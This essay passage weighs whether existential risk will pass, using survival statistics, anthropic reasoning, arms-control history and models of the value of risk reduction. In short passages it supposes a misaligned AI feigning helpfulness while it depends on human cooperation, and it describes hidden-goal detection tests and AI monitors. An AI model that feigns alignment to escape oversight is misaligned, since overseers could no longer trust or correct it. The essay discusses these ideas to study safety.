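Stone's sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), considers a limit on how much energy and matter each civilisation may own. For example, if causing vacuum decay required the energy of 100 stars, a limit of one star each might prevent it. But someone would have to stop civilisations from combining their stars, and an enforcer powerful enough to do this could become a tyrant or cause the disaster itself. Stone's estimate of the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent.

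Finnveden is more hopeful, because he expects very capable AI to arrive long before people settle other stars. If that AI is aligned, there should be plenty of time to find a solution, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything catastrophic. Copies of the same monitor could apply the same rules at every star without waiting years for instructions. But they would also share any hidden flaw, which could endanger every settlement.

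Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have solved these problems. Waiting 1,000 years would expose humanity to only about a 0.1 per cent chance of a natural existential catastrophe, by Ord's estimate. Cirkovic objects that a humanity confined to Earth would leave the galaxy to any other intelligent species and be an easy target for hostile ones. A ban would also have to stop everyone, since a single group that left could begin settling one star after another.

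## How would the approach to safety look, and could anyone tell?

People would want to know when they had met one of these conditions. If they wrongly believed that the danger was over, they might drop the precautions that had kept them alive. They might also fail to realize that it was over, and keep worldwide surveillance or a ban on interstellar travel for centuries longer than necessary.

### What people would see on the way

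If wealth makes people safe, the hazard should peak and then slowly fall, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The spending on safety would be much easier to notice than the fall. By a rough calculation with the same equations, within about sixty years of the peak people would be giving up half of what they could consume, but the hazard would be only about a quarter lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that a leap in technology may make survival seem less likely, because the hazard rises sooner, even when the total risk has fallen. People therefore couldn't tell from a rising hazard alone whether safety or disaster lay ahead.

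If dangerous discoveries are running out, people should meet fewer surprises like Castle Bravo. But some surprises take a long time to come to light, as the damage from CFCs did. Suppose a hidden danger takes 50 years on average to be discovered, with the same chance of discovery each year. Twenty years after a group of inventions appeared, people would know of only about a third of their dangers, so the most recent decades would always look safer than they were.

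Better social organisation would probably appear unevenly, in crises that end sooner and treaties that hold even when a government could gain by breaking them.

Aligned AI might end the danger in one step. The danger need not decline before then, and if Cotton-Barratt is right, it could be greatest in the stage just before mature AI. People might also fail to recognise the step when it came. An AI with the wrong goals could be helpful for as long as it needed people's cooperation, so its first years might look much like those of an aligned AI.

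People could distinguish real progress towards safety from a lull by asking what keeps the risk low. If two countries are at peace because their leaders trust each other, a new leader can end the peace within months, but a bad leader matters much less when neither country has the means to destroy civilisation. The best sign of safety would be a risk that stayed low even when rivals were hostile, money was short and people had forgotten the last disaster.

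A long quiet period can create danger. Ord thought highly of the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control before Covid, but both disappointed him. One hypothesis he mentions is that they could have managed such a crisis a generation earlier but lost the skill because they hadn't needed it for decades.

### What a quiet record can prove

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that has never happened. If the hazard is h per century, the survival formula gives the chance of getting through T centuries without a catastrophe as exp(−hT), which falls to 5 per cent when hT is about 3. So after T quiet centuries, one can rule out a hazard above 3/T per century with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a higher hazard would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by then.

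| Years without a catastrophe | Highest hazard per century not ruled out | Chance of catastrophe per century at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 81 (since 1945) | 3.7 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Humanity's survival since Hiroshima does not rule out even a 97 per cent risk per century. Confirming by observation that the risk was below 0.1 per cent per century would take about 300,000 years, which is longer than most anthropologists a few decades ago thought our species could have existed.

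Even under a less strict standard than 95 per cent confidence, quiet years should shift people's opinions only a little. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be one in six or one in 1,000 per century. After one century without a catastrophe, their confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50 to about 55 per cent. After ten, it should be about 86 per cent.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so counting them would be a quicker way to estimate the risk. If one near miss in 100 led to catastrophe, a risk of 0.1 per cent per century would mean one near miss every thousand years. Confirming such a low rate would still take about 3,000 years without a near miss. Nobody knows the true ratio, and governments keep near misses secret. The public did not learn what Arkhipov had done until about forty years later.

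Even ordinary wars are too rare to show quickly whether the risk has fallen. Since 1945 there have been fewer large wars between states than the earlier record would suggest, and historians call this period the long peace. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares it with simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changes. If large wars kept occurring at the postwar rate of about one every 13 years, it would take roughly another century to show that the peace was more than chance.

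People have mistaken such runs for trends before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought wars were becoming rarer because his country had been at peace for nearly forty years. When he wrote, a new war had already broken that peace, and the two world wars were still to come.

### The bound on natural risk

The record is long enough to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that if natural hazards had a constant one-in-87,000 chance per year of causing extinction, our species would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long. At one in 14,000 per year, the chance would have been about one in a million.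 They therefore think the true rate is probably below one in 87,000 per year and almost certainly below one in 14,000.

The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. Applying the same reasoning to that period lowers the first bound to one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century, which is close to Ord's estimate for natural risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked these figures against other evidence. Mammal species have typically died out at rates well below the bounds, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Supervolcanoes are an apparent exception, but their eruptions need not threaten the species. One estimate is that an eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years. The largest of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in southern Africa thrived before and after it.

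The method works only if the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Technology has not made asteroid impacts more frequent, so the distant past is a fair guide to that risk, but not to the risk from nuclear weapons, which did not exist then. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times the highest of these bounds on natural risk.

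Modern life can also make an old hazard worse, as when aeroplanes spread a natural disease. The bound still helps somewhat here, because anyone who claims that natural disease now has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. Each would start with no track record, as any new technology does.

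### Do survivors see a biased record?

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people will find no such event in their history however dangerous the world has been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate the danger. In their example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a period of a million years, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. Of the histories that end with survivors, only one in 11 contains an eruption, so survivors who relied on their own record would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

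Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks the fact that survival is also evidence. Suppose that people find traces of two eruptions in 22 million years and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per million years is one-half or one in 11. If they take their survival for granted, the two eruptions favour one-half by about 15 to one, because the lucky survivors of such a dangerous world should find roughly two. But they would have had only about one chance in 500,000 of surviving for 22 million years in that world, compared with a 15 per cent chance if the figure were one in 11. When their survival is counted along with the eruptions, the evidence favours one in 11, the frequency in the record, by about 5,000 to one.

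Thomas makes the same point with a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's history. She would exist even if eruptions had killed everyone on Earth, so she can treat humanity's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about the eruptions. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is not evidence about volcanoes, so he should draw the same conclusion.

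This is persuasive, but it relies on an assumption that some philosophers dispute. Thomas thinks people should match their expectations to the known chances, as they do with a coin toss, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Theorists still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another method.

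The dispute makes little difference to the bound on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered that a species may need a long time to develop language or science before it can study its past. In their simplest model, this weakens the bound by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, so they would find only a short history behind them. The bound fails only if early science is almost impossible, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks the bound needs no correction. Even if he is right, there are only 81 years of evidence about nuclear weapons.

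People can sometimes study a hazard before it strikes. Ćirković and colleagues accept that searching the sky for asteroids is now more important for estimating the danger than dating old craters. Nobody can survey future inventions or conflicts in the same way.

### Two dangers that seemed to be over

After the Cold War, the superpowers were no longer enemies and dismantled thousands of nuclear warheads, but they kept thousands more, along with the systems for launching them quickly. Many people thought the danger of nuclear war had ended. In January 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

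Nielsen (2026) says in *Which Future?* that people who think the nuclear threat is over are mistaking a pause for an end. The remaining warheads could destroy every city of more than 100,000 people.

The treaties that limited these weapons depended on governments' continued support. According to *Правила Судного дня*, a history of arms control from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States left the treaty on missile defence in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019. Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban in 2023. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The number of people working on the problem also fell. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped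 funding it, and that experts had to leave the field.

The eradication of smallpox was a more complete success. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Vaccination had removed the natural hazard, so a change of government could not bring it back.

Laboratories still had the virus, however. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, which she almost certainly caught from a laboratory in her building. The Soviet Union developed the virus as a weapon. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep stocks of it. By 2018, Canadian researchers had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from made-to-order DNA, so destroying those stocks might no longer be enough to prevent smallpox from returning.

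Governments stopped routine smallpox vaccination because the disease was gone, and most people now have no immunity. A deliberate release of the virus could do more harm than in 1970. Eradication was still an enormous benefit, since smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but it replaced a natural risk with a smaller one that depends on what people do.

### How Ord's assessments have moved

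When Ord returned to his estimates in 2024, he thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst of the four standard emissions scenarios. It was on course for somewhere between the two lowest.

Events since then have supported his view that nuclear risk was rising. Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August, a source in the Russian foreign ministry said there were no talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the American Arms Control Association, told the newspaper he had no information that the United States had exceeded the old limits, but that there were many signs it was preparing to expand its arsenal. France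 also plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported in October.

Larger arsenals could affect how destructive a nuclear war would be, as well as how likely it is. Ord rated the existential risk from nuclear weapons fairly low partly because scientists knew of no way a war with the existing arsenals would lead to extinction.

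Covid gave mixed evidence about whether the world is getting safer from pandemics. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several teams had one ready within a year. Ord was also encouraged by how rarely people infected each other on aeroplanes, which have very good air filters. But he had expected at least a burst of spending on biodefence after the pandemic, and this did not happen in Britain or the United States.

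AI has since added to the uncertainty. The developers of Evo 2, an openly available AI model trained on genomes, left out the viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, so that it would be bad at designing them. Nielsen thinks users could almost certainly undo this precaution with further training.

In 2024, Ord was somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents pursuing goals. He also thought their abilities might level off near the human level, because they learned from human writing. Both reasons for reassurance are weaker now, because companies have since built agents from language models and trained them by rewarding success as well as by imitation.

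Ord gave no new estimates, because he had rounded most of his earlier ones to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed by that much. The total risk would have to fall by a factor of about 170 to get from one in six per century to 0.1 per cent, and his review describes no change that large.

### Turning the goalposts into tests

Since waiting cannot settle the matter, people would need tests that they could complete within a lifetime. To find out whether dangerous discoveries were coming to an end, governments could pay teams of experts to look for new ones and see how often they succeeded. By the rule of three, if 300 searches found nothing, the chance that the next would succeed could still be as high as 1 per cent. A better searcher might also find what all 300 had missed. Nielsen observes that "a very slow-moving species" discovered the dangers we know about, and that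 superintelligence might find others a hundred times faster. The searches could also produce a dangerous new weapon.

Total spending on safety is an imperfect measure of whether wealth is making humanity safer from existential risk, because much of the money goes to dangers people have met many times. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, about 3,000 times Ord's estimate of what the whole world spent specifically on existential risk in 2020. Flying has become roughly 50 times safer per passenger in 50 years, partly because airlines learn from crashes and lose money when they have them. Humanity can't learn to prevent existential catastrophes this way, because it would not recover from the first one.

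It would be better to measure how well the defences work. For example, inspectors could release a harmless microbe at an airport without warning and time how long the authorities took to notice it. Good results would be reassuring about similar attacks, but much less so about attacks the inspectors had not thought of.

New institutions could show that they work by enforcing their rules even when someone powerful wanted to break them. A treaty that inspectors could still enforce during a war scare would be much better evidence than one that had never faced a crisis. However, a permanent world tyranny might also have no wars, illegal weapons or crises, so people would also have to check that they could still criticise and remove their rulers.

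A settlement on Mars could show that it was self-sufficient by doing without supplies from Earth, but ten years would not be long enough. By the rule of three, a settlement that survived ten years alone could still have a 26 per cent chance of collapsing in each later year. Even a settlement that survived a century alone would have shown only that it could live without Earth, which would not protect it from an AI or a disease that reached both planets.

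For intelligence, researchers could test whether they understood AI systems well enough to find hidden goals. One team would train secret goals into some systems and not others, and a second team would try to identify the systems that had them. If the second team were always right, that would be real progress. But goals that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, and the methods might fail on a more capable system. Nielsen argues that a civilisation must solve the alignment problem "over and over again", because even machines that replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors. A good result would therefore need repeating for each new kind of mind. If AI systems were by then doing most of the testing, people would also need a way to check those systems.

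## What does the answer change about what to do now?

People will have to set priorities long before they could complete such tests. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that they cannot do so without knowing whether the danger will pass. In his view, a high risk of catastrophe is not reason enough to prioritize reducing it, because if the risk will stay high, reducing it now gains humanity only a little time.

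### If the danger never passes

Thorstad begins with a simple model that comes from Ord. Every century humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

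Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and everything people can expect after it. The benefit is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but less of a future to save. Removing a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent and half a century when it is 2 per cent.

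Thorstad tries several ways of making the benefit larger. Later centuries might be worth more, because more people might be alive and their lives might be better. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries. If it grows with the cube, the same cut is worth about 60, or about 75 million if the risk is only 0.2 per cent. If value stays constant, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century at once is worth only five-ninths of a century.

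These results can affect where money should go. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes, assuming that this would cut the risk by 1 per cent. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. Thorstad points out that Millett and Snyder-Beattie ignored every other threat to humanity. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also reduces biological risk for only one century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

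If the danger is high and permanent, people who want to do the most good may have to focus on nearer-term problems. But some work on existential risk would still be worthwhile to protect people alive now. If Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk referred entirely to the risk of everyone being killed, cutting that risk by a tenth would save about 130 million people alive today in expectation.

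### If the danger passes

Now suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, q. The safe period, if humanity reaches it, is worth

V_safe = v(1 − q)/q

Humanity has to survive all N perilous centuries to get there. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of that by fr(1 − r)^(N−1), so the benefit is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

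The first term is the gain during the perilous period, and it is always smaller than fv. Nearly all of any large benefit must come from the second term, which shrinks exponentially as the perilous period gets longer. *High risk, low reward* gives these values, in present centuries, for cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
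|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The main text of Thorstad's draft pairs 160 centuries with a post-peril risk of 0.1 per cent, but the formula and his own table give 16.)

The danger must therefore end soon, and the risk afterwards must be very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

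A short perilous period also removes much of the conflict between pessimism and urgency. If the danger will last N centuries, reducing it by a given fraction becomes more valuable as the risk per century rises, until that risk reaches 1/N. This limit is 50 per cent if the danger will last two centuries and 10 per cent if it will last ten.

The case for spending on pandemics is also stronger if the danger will eventually end. Suppose it ends after two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent. By a rough calculation that counts the next million years, a programme that worked for only one century would save a year of life for between $35 and $99. If the danger were permanent, the same programme would cost at least $35,000 for each year of life saved.

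The formula also favours work on the safe period itself. Lowering the post-peril risk from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent is worth about 71 centuries in the two-century case, compared with 16 for cutting this century's risk by a tenth. But nobody knows how to change a risk so far in the future, and the change would have to last.

### Does a small chance of lasting safety settle it?

The second term can matter even to someone who doubts that the danger will pass. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent per century for ever, and gives a 1 per cent chance to a two-century time of perils followed by Shulman's risk of one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries to her, and all but a tenth of a century of that comes from the 1 per cent possibility. At Shulman's own better-than-even odds, the cut would be worth thousands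 of centuries.

However, the credence must be in the hypothesis that the risk is high now and will be low later, rather than that it was low all along. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a permanent risk of 20 per cent per century and a permanent risk of 0.02 per cent per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century to the expected future under either hypothesis, so it adds a tenth of a century overall. If she instead multiplied the average risk she could remove by the average future she could save, she would get 25 centuries, because she would be combining the high risk under one hypothesis with the long future under the other.

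Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong enough version of the time of perils hypothesis is true can make existential risk work astronomically valuable. He replies that such a low probability still makes the work much less valuable than its supporters assume. If the world becoming safe would mean that an action does 10^15 times as much good as the best alternative, a credence of one in 100,000 that it will become safe reduces the expected advantage to a factor of 10^10. Doubts about whether the future will be good, or about the moral theory behind the calculation, may reduce it further. He does not claim that any one of these doubts is decisive.

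He also argues that the form of the hypothesis matters. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01 per cent a century after two perilous centuries, but returns to 20 per cent in every twentieth century. Cutting today's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 1.6 centuries instead of 160. Dangerous inventions and reckless leaders will presumably keep appearing, so occasional returns to high risk seem quite likely unless something prevents them.

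Thorstad thinks a path on which risk rises, falls almost to zero and stays there forever is so specific that people should give it less than one chance in a million unless they have an argument for it. Some of his critics reply that humanity has already survived about 3,000 centuries, so low risk is the normal condition. On their view, a permanent jump to high risk would be just as surprising as a temporary one, and most of the surprise comes from the claim that risk is high now. A serious infection also sharply raises a person's chance of dying, which usually falls again if she recovers.

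This reply gives some reason to doubt a credence as low as one in a million, but it does not make a return to safety likely. A patient who recovers no longer has the infection, whereas humanity will still know how to make its weapons. The past was safe partly because nobody could destroy humanity, and that condition will not return by itself. Risk could also fall too late, or not far enough, to change the sum much.

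The answer therefore depends mostly on the positive arguments. *High risk, low reward* leaves out what many people consider the best of them, that aligned AI will end the danger. Rethink Priorities' analysis gives reasons to doubt that argument, but they fall far short of showing that its chance of being right is only one in a million.

There is still a limit to how far small probabilities should guide anyone. Suppose someone gives one chance in a billion to a two-century time of perils followed by a future worth 10^15 centuries. By her calculation, cutting today's risk by a tenth is worth 16,000 centuries, although she is almost certain that this future will never happen. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous gains override everything else. Many think this is a good reason to reject a theory, but they disagree about what should replace it. A credence of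 10 per cent in lasting safety doesn't raise this problem, since people buy fire insurance against much smaller risks.

### What a richer model adds

A model with century-long time steps cannot represent a treaty that lasts five years, so Muñoz Morán uses yearly steps in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. He also lets the effects of an action last for different lengths of time, allows for a second perilous period and adds several patterns of growth in value. In one example, the yearly risk is 0.22 per cent for a century (about one in five in total) and 0.01 per cent afterwards. If the world will end after 10,000 years anyway, halving the risk for the next five years is worth about 28.6 years of the present world.

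Most real actions would do much less. These are his results for an action that cuts the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years, expressed as time in a world like today's:

| Path of risk | Value stays constant | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | about 4 hours | about 4 months |
| One perilous period | about 3 days | about 54,600 years |
| Two perilous periods | about 2.7 days | about 44,100 years |

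If value stays constant, a time of perils makes the action about 18 times as valuable. If value grows cubically, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the action's value is multiplied by a further six million, because safety gives the growth time to happen. Value probably cannot grow this way for ever. If it grows quickly but levels off, the action is worth about 8,600 years in Muñoz Morán's time of perils, though this depends on where he puts the ceiling.

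He seems to assume a risk of about 0.01 per cent a year once the time of perils ends. That is about 1 per cent per century, which is 10,000 times Shulman's figure. People who believe in lasting safety would therefore put the benefits of a time of perils much higher.

A second perilous period reduces the value by less than a fifth, but ten further periods with a one-in-five risk each would leave only about 11 per cent of it.

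Extending an action's effect matters most when the effect is short. If risk and value stay constant, extending the effect from one year to five makes the action five times as valuable, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions would reduce risk for more than 50 years. Governments repeal laws, new technology makes defences obsolete, and somebody else might have taken the same precaution a few years later.

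### Hurry or wait?

If reaching safety requires a dangerous step, people also have to decide when to take it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that faster growth can lower the total risk, but only if technology eventually leads to safer conditions.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the economist Matt Clancy weighs how much science as a whole improves health and incomes against the risk that it could enable someone to engineer a terrible pandemic. He uses forecasts from a tournament in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records disagreed widely about the chance that such capabilities would end civilisation. Faster science is clearly beneficial if he leaves out that chance, but if he includes it, the answer depends on whose forecasts one trusts and how much one cares about the long-run future.

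The value of delaying a new technology also depends on how long its dangers last. If they carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year for as long as civilisation exists, a year's delay means one less year of that risk by any given later date. If they are transition risks, which arise only while the technology is being introduced, a pause just postpones them unless people use the time to prepare.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, leaving future generations out. People now have an average of about 40 years left to live, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching it would give people longer lives on average unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97 per cent.

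Waiting may be better than either, because researchers could make the launch safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards and k is the rate at which the launch risk declines. Suppose that the launch risk is 20 per cent now and falls by a tenth of its value each year. People should wait about eight months, until the risk is 18.6 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, they should wait a little over nine years. They accept such high risks because, on these assumptions, anyone who waits has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year.

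Most of Bostrom's many refinements leave the best delay fairly short. People who value distant years less have reason to wait longer, and the old and the sick have reason to wait less. A medical breakthrough that let people live much longer without superintelligence could also justify a longer wait. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, because researchers could then study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it. But he warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret military projects or leave behind a powerful apparatus of control, and he does not recommend any particular policy.

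Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would do a different calculation. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom mentions, humanity faces a background risk from other causes until a successful launch ends it. Humanity should wait as long as another year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of surviving until the launch. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 per cent. If the background risk is 0.01 per cent a year, it should wait about 51 years. Even if the only background risk were from natural hazards, which Ord puts at one in 10,000 per century, humanity should launch after about 94 years.

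In this model, any constant background risk eventually makes launching better than waiting, because each year of research removes less danger than the last while the background risk stays the same. This depends on the launch making humanity safe. If the same background risk continued afterwards, waiting would not reduce humanity's chance of survival, and humanity should wait for as long as research kept making the launch safer. Bostrom's case for haste does not depend on lasting security, because it rests on longer lives for people who would otherwise die soon.

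### Should security come first?

The discussion so far has treated survival as the aim and the quality of the future as fixed. Muñoz Morán sets aside actions that would improve the future rather than lengthen it, though he thinks they deserve their own analysis. In work from 2025 and 2026, MacAskill argues that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what it might, so improving the futures in which it survives may matter more than making survival more likely. For example, a free and prosperous civilisation might give its citizens excellent lives but neglect the interests of the digital minds that work for them.

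Suppose that humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving, and that if it survives it will achieve 20 per cent of the best it could. The expected value of the future is then about 17 per cent of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise this only to 20 per cent, but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 83 per cent, a gain 20 times as large. This comparison leaves out how hard each gain is to achieve, and people agree much more about what would kill them than about what would make a future ideal.

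Whether the danger passes makes little difference to how reducing this century's risk compares with making every century better. If this century's risk is one in six, cutting it by 5 per cent raises the expected value of the whole future by 1 per cent. Making every century 1 per cent better has the same effect. Both benefits grow with the length of the future. *High risk, low reward* likewise suggests that a high lasting risk would reduce the value of other ways of improving the distant future.

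However, an improvement must last as long as humanity does, whereas a reduction in risk needs to work only until the danger has passed. Suppose the risk is one in six per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century after that. If the 1 per cent improvement faded after ten centuries, it would be worth only about a hundredth as much as the cut in risk. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest if people will soon make decisions that permanently set the character of civilisation, as they might when they decide what values to give superintelligence and who will control it.

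Such decisions could also undermine Ord's plan to put safety first. Suppose that one route to security gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of surviving but permanently fixes values that would achieve only 20 per cent of the best possible future. Another gives an 85 per cent chance of surviving but leaves people free to improve their values, which raises the expected achievement of survivors to 40 per cent. The second route is three times as likely to end in catastrophe, but its expected value is 34 per cent of the best possible future, compared with 19 per cent for the first.
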